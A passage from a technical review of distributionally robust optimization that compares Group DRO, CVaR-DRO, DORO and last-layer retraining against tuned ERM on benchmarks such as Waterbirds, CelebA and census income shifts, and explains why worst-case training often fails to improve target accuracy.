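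because a small group is likely to do worse on new examples than on its training examples. With $C=2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore continues to concentrate on the small group after its own loss has fallen below the others. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

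DRO can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, to form 64 groups. With these groups, DRO's worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty.

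### A better-tuned baseline

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size for every method, and ran each combination five times. They chose the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task is to recognise toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion or a gender.

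The experiments included two simple ways of balancing the groups. "Balanced sampling" is the upweighting method above. "Equal-sized groups" means randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | Equal-sized groups | Group DRO | DRO gain over ERM |
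|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | +1.6 |
| CelebA | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | +7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | +10.4 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | +8.6 |
| Mean | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 | +7.0 |

On Waterbirds, the gain from Group DRO fell from 27.7 points to 1.6, mainly because ERM did 21.8 points better. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with batches of 128 images, while the best ERM setting here used batches of 4. Group DRO also did 4.3 points worse than in the original experiments, possibly because the search doesn't seem to have included the group adjustment. Even Sagawa and colleagues' best Group DRO model, which reached 91.4%, beats the ERM model here by only 5.9 points.

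The gain on MultiNLI persisted, at 10.4 points here compared with 11.3 in the original experiments, and balancing achieved very little of it in either. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation is too mild for balancing to help much. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Making all six groups the same size keeps only about 9,100 of the 206,175 pairs, which loses a lot of data to remove a weak clue. Group DRO can give more weight to a group the model does poorly on without discarding the rest.

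On the other three datasets, training on equal-sized groups did slightly better than Group DRO on average (82.2% against 81.3%). It was also faster, at 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39. Discarding examples breaks the link between bird and background in the remaining data. Idrissi and colleagues argue that discarding, unlike reweighting, can change the model even without regularisation. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding examples can lower the worst-group error of an SVM when the data have heavy tails.

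All of these figures depend on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM (to about 57.9%), 14.9 for Group DRO (to about 65.6%) and 10.4 for equal-sized groups (to about 68.4%). Group DRO still did much better than ERM, but equal-sized groups did best. Using group labels to choose a model raised accuracy about twice as much as switching from ERM to Group DRO.

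This validation is more generous than that in WhyShift or TableShift. In Waterbirds, the validation data have the same balance of backgrounds as the test data, so choosing a model on them is close to oracle validation. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data.

### Retraining only the last layer

The earlier layers of a neural network turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer, usually a linear model, weights those features to make a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the earlier layers or the last layer caused the errors on Waterbirds.

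They trained ResNet-50 by ERM on several versions of the data, then tested each network on the original pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. When 95% of the training birds were on their usual background, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original pictures and 93.7% on grey. When all of them were, it was 38.4% on the original pictures and 94% on grey. So the network could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone, which reached 95.5% on grey. It relied on the background because its last layer gave the background too much weight.

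Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces the last layer of a network trained by ERM. Fitting the new layer amounts to logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are the same size. The only hyperparameter is the regularisation strength. The table compares worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
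| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| Mean | 60.8 | 82.0 | 81.5 |

Retraining one layer matched Group DRO on three datasets and fell 3 points short on MultiNLI, where balancing had also done poorly. The two methods lowered average accuracy by similar amounts, 3.4 points for the retrained layer and 2.9 for Group DRO.

Group DRO's mean gain over ERM is 21.2 points in this table and 7.0 in the previous one. Group DRO's accuracy is nearly the same in both, but ERM's is 12.7 points lower here because Kirichenko and colleagues used no group labels for their ERM baseline, even to choose its settings. Someone without group labels would get roughly this lower ERM accuracy, but couldn't use Group DRO either. Anyone who has the labels can also use them to tune ERM, so the 7-point gain is the more relevant estimate.

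The retrained layer had an advantage over Group DRO because Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it on validation data. They split the data in half to tune the regularisation, then refitted the layer on the whole set. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 pictures, and half of its waterbirds are on land. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training data, about 140 of the pictures show waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training data. Some of the method's success on Waterbirds may therefore come from extra examples of the rarest group. But unlike Group DRO, the method needs no group labels for the training data.

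### Pretraining and architecture

For images and text, choosing a base model mostly means choosing an architecture and pretraining. The comparisons above use one pretrained network per dataset, so they can't show whether this choice matters more than the objective, but they suggest that pretraining contributes a great deal. Cutting the groups in Waterbirds to equal size leaves 56 pictures in each, or 224 in all. A network trained on those 224 pictures classified 89.1% of the worst group correctly, which seems very unlikely without pretraining on ImageNet, where it had already learned what birds look like.

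Pretraining isn't always necessary for learning the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which gave away the answer in 95%, 99% or all of the training images, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. At 95% or 99%, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. At 100%, this still worked if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. A new last layer only reweights the features the network has already learned, so it can't help if the network never learned the useful one.

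In a test on ImageNet, training the whole network reduced its reliance on texture much more than retraining only the last layer. When texture and shape conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on them raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% after retraining the last layer and to 60.3% after training the entire network.

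Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues compared objectives and base models more directly in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They found that features learned by ERM were highly competitive with those from methods designed for group robustness, and that architecture and pretraining strongly affected feature quality. This resembles the result for tabular data, where the base model usually mattered more than the ambiguity set. But the finding is about features, and a network with excellent features can still have poor worst-group accuracy if its last layer relies on the background.

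### Other changes in the mix of groups

Waterbirds combines several problems that can also occur separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 methods on 12 image, text and medical datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. They split an input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the bird, and an attribute $a$, such as the background, and write the probability of outcome $y$ as

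$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The evidence from the bird should stay the same. The middle factor measures what the background adds, and $P(y)$ is how common each outcome is.

Suppose a bird on land is too blurred to recognise. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training data, but only 5% of them are on land, compared with 95% of landbirds. A model that learned these shares would give the blurred bird a 1.6% chance of being a waterbird. In the test data the background doesn't indicate the type of bird, so the correct probability is the share of waterbirds.

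Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift: spurious correlations, rare attributes, rare outcomes and attributes missing from the training data. The methods they tested improved worst-group accuracy under some kinds of shift but not others. Group DRO cannot directly optimise accuracy on a group that is missing from the training data. If the data contained no waterbirds on land, for example, that group would have no loss to minimise, and no mixture of the other groups would include it.

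They classify MultiNLI as having rare attributes but no spurious correlation, which fits Idrissi and colleagues' explanation of why balancing does little there. Group DRO's most dependable gain therefore comes on a dataset that differs from the standard case, in which the image background misleads the model.

Yang and colleagues found that when no group labels are available for validation, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst-predicted outcome class worked surprisingly well. This requires only the outcome labels, which anyone training a classifier already has.

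They also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other measures, including worst-case precision. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right. About 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, or 20 in every 1,000. A model that is right about 90% of the blond men and 90% of the others would find 18 of those 20 but also call 98 other men blond, so its precision would be 16%. Another model might find only 10 of the blond men but wrongly call 5 others blond, for a precision of 67%. The first model has far better worst-group accuracy, but which model is preferable depends on what the predictions are for.

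### Wholly new domains

A new domain is a harder test because the target is no longer a mixture of groups the model has seen. A model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then be tested on sketches. Group DRO can treat the three training styles as groups and minimise the loss on the worst of them, but sketches lie outside its ambiguity set.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the standard set of image tests for this problem. In its experiments, every method had the same tuning budget, and none, including Group DRO, beat ERM by more than one point on average. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and new wildlife cameras. Group DRO didn't reliably beat ERM on its new domains either.

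Group DRO did do well on CivilComments, which is also part of WILDS, but the shift there is between known groups that all appear in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 55.6% for ERM and 69.9% for Group DRO. Gains within the same benchmark can therefore be large or negligible, depending on whether the target is a new mixture of familiar groups or something unfamiliar.

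Quantile risk minimisation is a less demanding objective than group DRO, which guards against the single worst training domain, even if that domain is unusual. It treats the training domains as a sample of those the model may meet, and minimises the loss that the model should stay below in, say, 90% of them. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) tested it on two WILDS datasets, one of wildlife photographs and one of molecules, and on DomainBed with source validation. Robey claims state-of-the-art results for the thesis's domain-generalisation methods as a whole, but the gain may still be small, because tuned ERM was already so close to the best methods when DomainBed was introduced.

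### Generating the worst case

Recent work tries to escape the limits of both reweighting and Wasserstein DRO by using a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. Training looks for a version of it whose examples are as hard as possible for the predictor:

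$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim P_\theta}[f(w,x)]\qquad\text{with}\quad J(\theta,S_0)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $w$ denotes the predictor's parameters, $f$ its loss, $\theta$ the diffusion model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ the distribution of examples the diffusion model produces. The constraint limits $J$, the diffusion model's loss on the real data $S_0$, to keep its examples realistic. Training alternates between adjusting the diffusion model to produce harder examples and training the predictor on them.

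The limit on $J$ also bounds a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction from KL-DRO. The generated distribution must cover the real data but, unlike the distributions in KL-DRO, may contain new cases.

Wen and Yang tested this on renewable energy forecasts, using data from several places and years. Their method's average squared error was 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0288 for KL-DRO and 0.0342 for Wasserstein DRO. That is 64% less error than ordinary training, a larger improvement than most in the tabular benchmarks. But the result comes from the method's designers and covers a single forecasting task. In their main account of the experiment, they also don't say how much they tuned the ordinary model, which matters given the changes in the Waterbirds baseline.

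Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extend the method to other generative models and to image classification. They report that it beats earlier forms of DRO that use generative models. That comparison helps someone choose among robust methods, but it doesn't measure the gain over well-tuned ERM.

The clearest evidence for language models still comes from fine-tuning BERT. With equal tuning budgets, Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points on MultiNLI and 8.6 on CivilComments, at least as much as on the image datasets. These gains may not carry over to current models, because BERT is small and old by comparison, and a model pretrained on far more text may rely less on words such as "never".

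DRO can also be used to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks by CVaR-DRO, each on a different fraction of the highest-loss examples, from the worst half to all of them. It treats disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. The method beat comparable ones at recognising unfamiliar inputs and at selecting which medical cases to leave to someone else. Such a model can be useful even if it is no more accurate on the target, because it can show people when its predictions are unreliable.

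## Why does training for the worst case often fail to raise target accuracy?

There are at least five possible reasons. The real shift may lie outside the ambiguity set. The classifier that does best in the worst case may be the same one that does best on the source. The examples with the highest losses may be mislabelled. A large network may fit every training example however the examples are weighted. And a wide ambiguity set may make the model too conservative. Each reason explains only some of the failures.

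### The target may lie outside the set

If the target $Q$ belongs to the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, the worst-case loss puts a ceiling on the target loss:

$$L_Q(f)\le\max_{Q'\in\mathcal P}L_{Q'}(f).$$

DRO lowers the worst-case loss over a set of distributions. That loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the target loss only if the target is in the set. Even then, if the target is far from the worst case, the bound may be well above the loss ERM would have had on it, so lowering the bound may not raise target accuracy.

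Puerto Rico shows how wide a set may need to be. The difference in the share of high earners (41.1% in California, 10.6% in Puerto Rico) is enough on its own to put the two at a chi-square distance of

$$\frac{(0.411-0.106)^2}{0.411}+\frac{(0.589-0.894)^2}{0.589}\approx0.38,$$

or 0.19 in the notation that halves the sum, and any other difference can only add to it. The radii in WhyShift started at 0.01, so the smaller sets left Puerto Rico out.

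The decomposition in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, known as DISDE, shows which kind of change lowers accuracy. It compares the model's source and target losses on a shared distribution of people. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the features in the source and target, the shared density is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, which is high only where both are high. DISDE estimates this density by training a second classifier to tell source people from target people. It then weights each source example in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from the target, and each target example in proportion to the estimated probability that it came from the source, so the people who are hardest to classify count the most.

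Suppose office workers make up 80% of the source and 40% of the target, and farm workers make up the rest. A model misclassifies 10% of office workers and 30% of farm workers in the source, and 15% and 40% in the target. Its overall error rises from 14% to 30%. The shared mix is 64% office workers and 36% farm workers, which gives an error of 17.2% at the source's rates and 24.0% at the target's. So the Y|X-shift accounts for 6.8 of the 16 percentage points of added error, and the X-shift accounts for the other 9.2.

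The researchers tested this on shifts they had built themselves, using census data to predict who has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. DISDE attributed the loss mainly to people the model had rarely seen, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only over-represented, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%. A model trained in West Virginia without information on education was 61% accurate in Maryland. There DISDE pointed to a Y|X-shift, and adding education raised accuracy to 70%. (The method works with any model whose losses can be measured, and *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies it to a tabular foundation model.)

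Most of the large losses in WhyShift look like the Maryland case. Among source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues attribute over half the loss to Y|X-shift in 87.2% and over 60% of it in 70.2%. They report 169 such pairs, but that is the total number of pairs in their six natural settings, and no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%. Both percentages would fit 47 pairs, or a multiple of 47. Their introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%, but with either figure, Y|X-shifts cause most of the large losses. Liu and colleagues suspect that these shifts come from missing features, since a table records only a few facts about a person, while a photograph usually contains what is needed to label it.

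A large Y|X-shift doesn't prove that the target lies outside the set, because chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO can also change the relation between features and outcome. But they change it in whatever way hurts the current model most, and there is no reason to expect that change to resemble the one in Puerto Rico. The explanation is also incomplete, because DRO gained nothing in the shift from young to old Californians, where none of the loss came from a Y|X-shift and some of the sets contained the target.

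The Puerto Rican case shows what can work instead. Liu and colleagues looked for people whose characteristics predicted different incomes in the two places. They fitted one XGBoost model to each place, weighting both samples towards the mix of people the places shared, and then used a shallow decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. The disagreement was largest for college-educated women over 30 who worked 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, law and education. They therefore added the column for English proficiency.

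Adding the column raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.8% to 79.7%. That gain of 7.9 points compares with 4.3 for the best DRO method on the MLP. The column significantly improved target accuracy there for all 22 methods. It didn't help in South Dakota, however, so a feature that corrects one Y|X-shift may do nothing for another.

Collecting a little labelled data from the target depends less on a good guess. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 pairs of American states. They wrote each person's data as text, had a language model turn it into 4,096 numbers, and trained a small network on them. Further training on 32 labelled people from the target improved predictions of public health insurance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs. On two of the three tasks, when 64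 labelled people were available, using half of them for further training beat using all 64 to choose settings.

The mismatch between DRO's uncertainty set and the actual shift would explain why DRO did not reliably raise accuracy in the worst state, and why gains in one state disappeared in the next. The decomposition helps in choosing between reweighting, adding a feature and collecting new data.

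### The robust classifier may be the ordinary one

Even when the set contains the target distribution, reweighting may leave the classifier's answers unchanged. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues studied sets defined by f-divergences, a family of distances that includes chi-square and KL. They proved that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the model with the fewest errors on the source also has the fewest in the worst case.

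To see why, suppose a model is wrong on a share $e$ of the training examples. The worst case moves weight from right answers to wrong ones. All the wrong answers have the same loss, so nothing is gained by favouring one over another, and an f-divergence is convex, so spreading the extra weight evenly uses up the least of the radius. The result depends on $e$ and on nothing else about the model. For chi-square DRO it is

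$$\text{worst-case error}=e+\sqrt{\epsilon\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 100%, after which all models tie. With a radius of 0.25, a model that is wrong 20% of the time has a worst-case error of 40%, and one that is wrong 30% of the time has about 53%. It doesn't matter whether the errors fall evenly on everyone or all on one small group. Someone who chose hyperparameters by worst-case accuracy over such a set would choose the same ones as by source accuracy.

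A similar result holds for the smoother losses used in training, such as log loss. The robust model may be less confident than the ordinary one, but its prediction stays on the same side of 50%. Suppose 70% of people with certain features have low incomes, but the robust model predicts a high income for them. Its loss is then larger on the low earners, so the worst-case distribution would not make them rarer than 70%. Low incomes would still be more common, so predicting a high income can't be the best response to that distribution.

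This second result makes the strong assumptions that the model can represent any function and that the source distribution is known exactly. For real models trained on limited data, Hu and colleagues prove the weaker result that any solution of DRO (strictly, any point where its gradient is zero) is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily.

KL-DRO makes this easy to see. Its weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, so training with them is like minimising the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$. Log loss can be written as $\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for right answers and grows with the model's confidence. When $\tau=1$, the steeper loss is

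$$e^{\ell}=1+e^{-m}.$$

Apart from the constant, this is the exponential loss used in early boosting methods. KL-DRO therefore amounts to ordinary training on the same source distribution with a different standard loss.

A steeper loss can still produce a different classifier, especially if the model is too simple to fit the data well. So the theorems explain why DRO often ends up close to ERM, but they don't show that it must. They matter less when the outcome is a number and the same loss is used for training and testing, because the steeper loss may then give real protection.

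The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to tie the weights together within groups, as in Group DRO, but with a limit on how far the groups' shares can move. Chi-square DRO then has the objective

$$R+\sqrt\epsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z(R_z-R)^2},$$

at least for a small radius, where $p_z$ is the share of group $z$, $R_z$ its error and $R$ the overall error. Take two models that are both wrong 20% of the time, one of them equally in two halves of the data and the other on 10% of one half and 30% of the other. With individual weights and a radius of 0.25, both have a worst-case error of 40%. With group weights the first scores 20% and the second 25%, so the method can now prefer the more even model.

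Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets. They used the outcome classes as groups and set the KL-DRO radius to 0.5. The table gives average error rates in per cent.

| Training method | Error with no shift | Worst-case error when class shares change |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 18.3 | 34.0 |
| DRO with individual weights | 20.3 | 34.2 |
| DRO with group weights | 23.0 | 26.0 |

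Individual weights raised the ordinary error on all eight datasets and did not reduce the worst-case error. Group weights cut the worst-case error by 8 points but raised the ordinary error by 4.7 points. The test data followed exactly the kind of shift assumed in training, so the result shows that the method works for that kind of shift, but not how it would perform in a new state.

This theory fits the small average differences between ERM and the reweighting methods in WhyShift. It also fits the tests on TabPFN-3, where chi-square DRO did worse than ERM but DRO with estimated groups did much better. The remedy is to group data that are likely to change together, such as data collected in the same place or at the same time. WhyShift's census tasks group people by sex, but there is little reason to think that the shares of men and women are the main difference between states.

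### The hardest examples may be wrong

A steeper loss also makes training more sensitive to bad data. If 1% of the labels are wrong and CVaR-DRO trains on the worst 10% of examples, the wrong labels can make up a tenth of what it trains on. If 5% are wrong, they can make up half.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by discarding the highest losses before looking for the worst case. For each batch of $n$ examples, it sorts the losses, drops the highest $\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor$, computes the CVaR or chi-square objective on the rest, and takes a gradient step. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the share to discard, not the radius.) The examples stay in the dataset, so one dropped early in training can count again later if the model comes to fit it better.

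In the earlier batch, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, CVaR-DRO over the worst half gave a score of 0.85. If DORO discards a quarter of the batch, it removes the example with a loss of 1.2, and the worst half of the remaining three averages 0.40. The model is then no longer trained to fit the discarded example, which helps if the example is mislabelled but is a drawback if it belongs to a rare kind of person.

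Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years, to show that outliers make DRO inaccurate and unstable. On the original 5,049 training examples, DRO was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch even though its loss fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model by ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, doing this five times in total. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM became only slightly worse, while DRO became much worse.

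The flipped labels show clearly that noise hurts DRO more than ERM. The first half of the experiment is harder to interpret, because reoffending is difficult to predict and many of the 1,000 discarded people probably had correctly recorded but surprising outcomes. DRO may do badly on such data even if it contains no recording errors.

Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on photographs from CelebA and comments from CivilComments, using more groups than the Group DRO experiments did. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in per cent.

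| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR-DRO | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

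DORO's best result was on CelebA, where CVaR-DORO beat CVaR-DRO by 5.7 points on the worst group and 10.1 points on average. Chi-square DORO gained only 0.6 points on the worst group there and lost 1.7 on average, although the paper describes DORO's gains as consistent. On COMPAS, the gains over ERM were 0.4 points or less. On CivilComments, they were 2.6 and 3.4 points on the worst group, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers always used group labels in the validation data to choose the model, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

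DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points with CVaR-DRO and 4.0 with CVaR-DORO. For chi-square DRO, discarding outliers reduced it from 8.9 to 1.6.

Theory suggests that chi-square DRO is more vulnerable to outliers than CVaR DRO. If the losses on clean data have a bounded fourth moment, training with DORO leaves an excess worst-case loss of at most order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for chi-square, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of outliers, and no method can improve on these rates. Halving the share of outliers therefore cuts the bound by about 41% for CVaR but only 16% for chi-square.

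On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO discarded 0.5% of each batch, and it fell when DORO discarded too much. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, so a method that discards 1% could in principle discard all of them.

Outliers help explain why DRO is unstable and why it can do worse than ERM instead of merely matching it. They probably aren't the main problem in WhyShift, where both DORO methods did worse on average than the versions that keep every example. If labels are unreliable, it makes sense to check the highest-loss examples by hand, or to discard a share close to the suspected error rate.

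### Large networks can fit every example anyway

Zhai, Dan and colleagues, who also developed DORO, later proposed an explanation that applies even to clean data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) considers any method that gives each training example a weight, which may change from step to step, and updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. This covers CVaR-DRO, chi-square DRO and Group DRO, with ERM as the special case of equal weights. They show that if a large enough model trains until it fits every example, the weights do not affect the final model.

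The simplest case is a linear model with more features than examples, trained on squared loss. Suppose there are two examples, with features $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and outcomes 1 and 0. Many sets of model weights fit both, including $(1,0,0)$. But each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the two feature vectors to the model's weights. Starting from zero, the model can only reach combinations of those vectors, and the only combination that fits both outcomes is

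$$\tfrac23(1,0,1)-\tfrac13(0,1,1)=\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right).$$

Giving the first example ten times the weight changes the steps training takes, but the final model is the same. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, each with 784 pixels. ERM, fixed group weights and Group DRO all converged to the same model.

The theorem requires that the examples' feature vectors be linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others) and that the training error fall to zero. The error will reach zero if the learning rate is small enough and the weight on each example settles at a positive value. CVaR-DRO gives many examples no weight, so it doesn't automatically meet the condition on weights.

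A second theorem extends the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. This theorem also requires training to continue indefinitely, the last layer's weights to start at zero, and the network's non-linear function to be smooth. It therefore doesn't cover the popular ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and so has a kink at zero.

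In classification with log loss, the model's weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. A linear model approaches the boundary with the widest margin, as an SVM does, regardless of how the examples are weighted. The theory doesn't extend this result to wide networks trained without regularisation.

Weak regularisation doesn't change much either. If the training error of a regularised wide network falls below $\delta$ on squared loss, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt\delta$. Reweighting can have much effect only if the penalty is strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data. Sagawa and colleagues had already seen this with Group DRO on images.

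The theorem also doesn't apply when training is stopped early, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, though they point out that early stopping hasn't produced reliable gains in realistic tests. Another objection is that networks of ordinary width may behave quite differently from very wide ones.

The theory seems a poor explanation for the income results in WhyShift. With nine features and 20,000 people, some people are likely to have identical features but different incomes, and no model can fit them all. The theory explains much better why Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA under standard training, where the network could fit almost every picture.

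Stronger regularisation and earlier stopping are the obvious remedies. Zhai and colleagues also recommend more varied data or a better starting point, such as a pretrained network, because both affect where training ends. A third possibility is to change the loss. With an exponential tail, multiplying an example's loss by 10 gives

$$10\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log 10)},$$

which is the same as asking for 2.3 more units of margin. That becomes negligible as the margins grow. With a loss that falls like $1/m$, the same weight asks for ten times the margin, and the difference persists however long training lasts. For linear classifiers, this makes the final boundary depend on the weights.

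### A wide set makes the model too cautious

A wider uncertainty set includes more possible targets, but once it is wide enough, the safest prediction is one that favours neither answer. Suppose there are two equally common occupations, and 20% of people in the first have high incomes, compared with 80% in the second. Predicting income from occupation is then right for 80% of people and wrong for the other 20%.

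CVaR-DRO with parameter $\alpha$ can raise the share of exceptions from 20% to $0.2/\alpha$. With log loss, the model's best response is to assign people in the first occupation a probability of a high income equal to that share, capped at 50%, and people in the second the same probability of a low income. The table shows the resulting log loss for targets with different shares of exceptions.

| $\alpha$ | Predicted chance, first occupation | Loss, 20% exceptions | Loss, 30% exceptions | Loss, 40% exceptions |
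|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 20% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.67 | 30% | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 or less | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A moderate set gives a lower loss than ERM if the shift is about the expected size, and a higher loss otherwise. But accuracy is the same in each of the first three rows (80%, 70% and 60% for the three targets), because the predicted probabilities stay on the same side of 50%. In the last row the model ignores occupation, so its accuracy falls to 50%, even though occupation is informative in all three targets.

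The same problem arises with any number of features. When a model gets an example wrong, it has given the true outcome a probability of 50% or less, so the log loss is at least 0.69. If the model is wrong on at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples, the worst case in CVaR-DRO can consist entirely of errors, and the model's score is then at least 0.69. A model that gives everybody a 50% chance also scores 0.69. In WhyShift, the MLP misclassified 19% of Californians, and the available values of $\alpha$ included 0.1. At that value, a model with a similar error rate on its training data can't score better on the DRO objective than one that gives everybody a 50% chance.

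The CelebA experiments with DORO support the same conclusion. The smallest of the 16 groups made up about 0.8% of the data, so $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.008 for the guarantee that motivates the method to cover it. Yet Zhai and colleagues found that CVaR-DORO did best on the worst group at $\alpha = 0.25$, which is far too high for the guarantee to cover the smallest group. Average accuracy also generally rose with $\alpha$.

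Validation on source data should reject the most cautious models, but it can fail to when one outcome is much more common than the other. A model that ignores the features may then score nearly as well as one that uses them.

Excessive caution may therefore explain why some robust models gave everyone the same answer, though a few models trained by ERM did that too. The simplest precaution is to include ERM in the search by allowing a radius of zero or $\alpha=1$. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the radius for grouped DRO by cross-validation, estimating both the overall error and how much the error varies between groups. The user can then widen the set only while the groups become more equal and the loss of overall accuracy remains acceptable.
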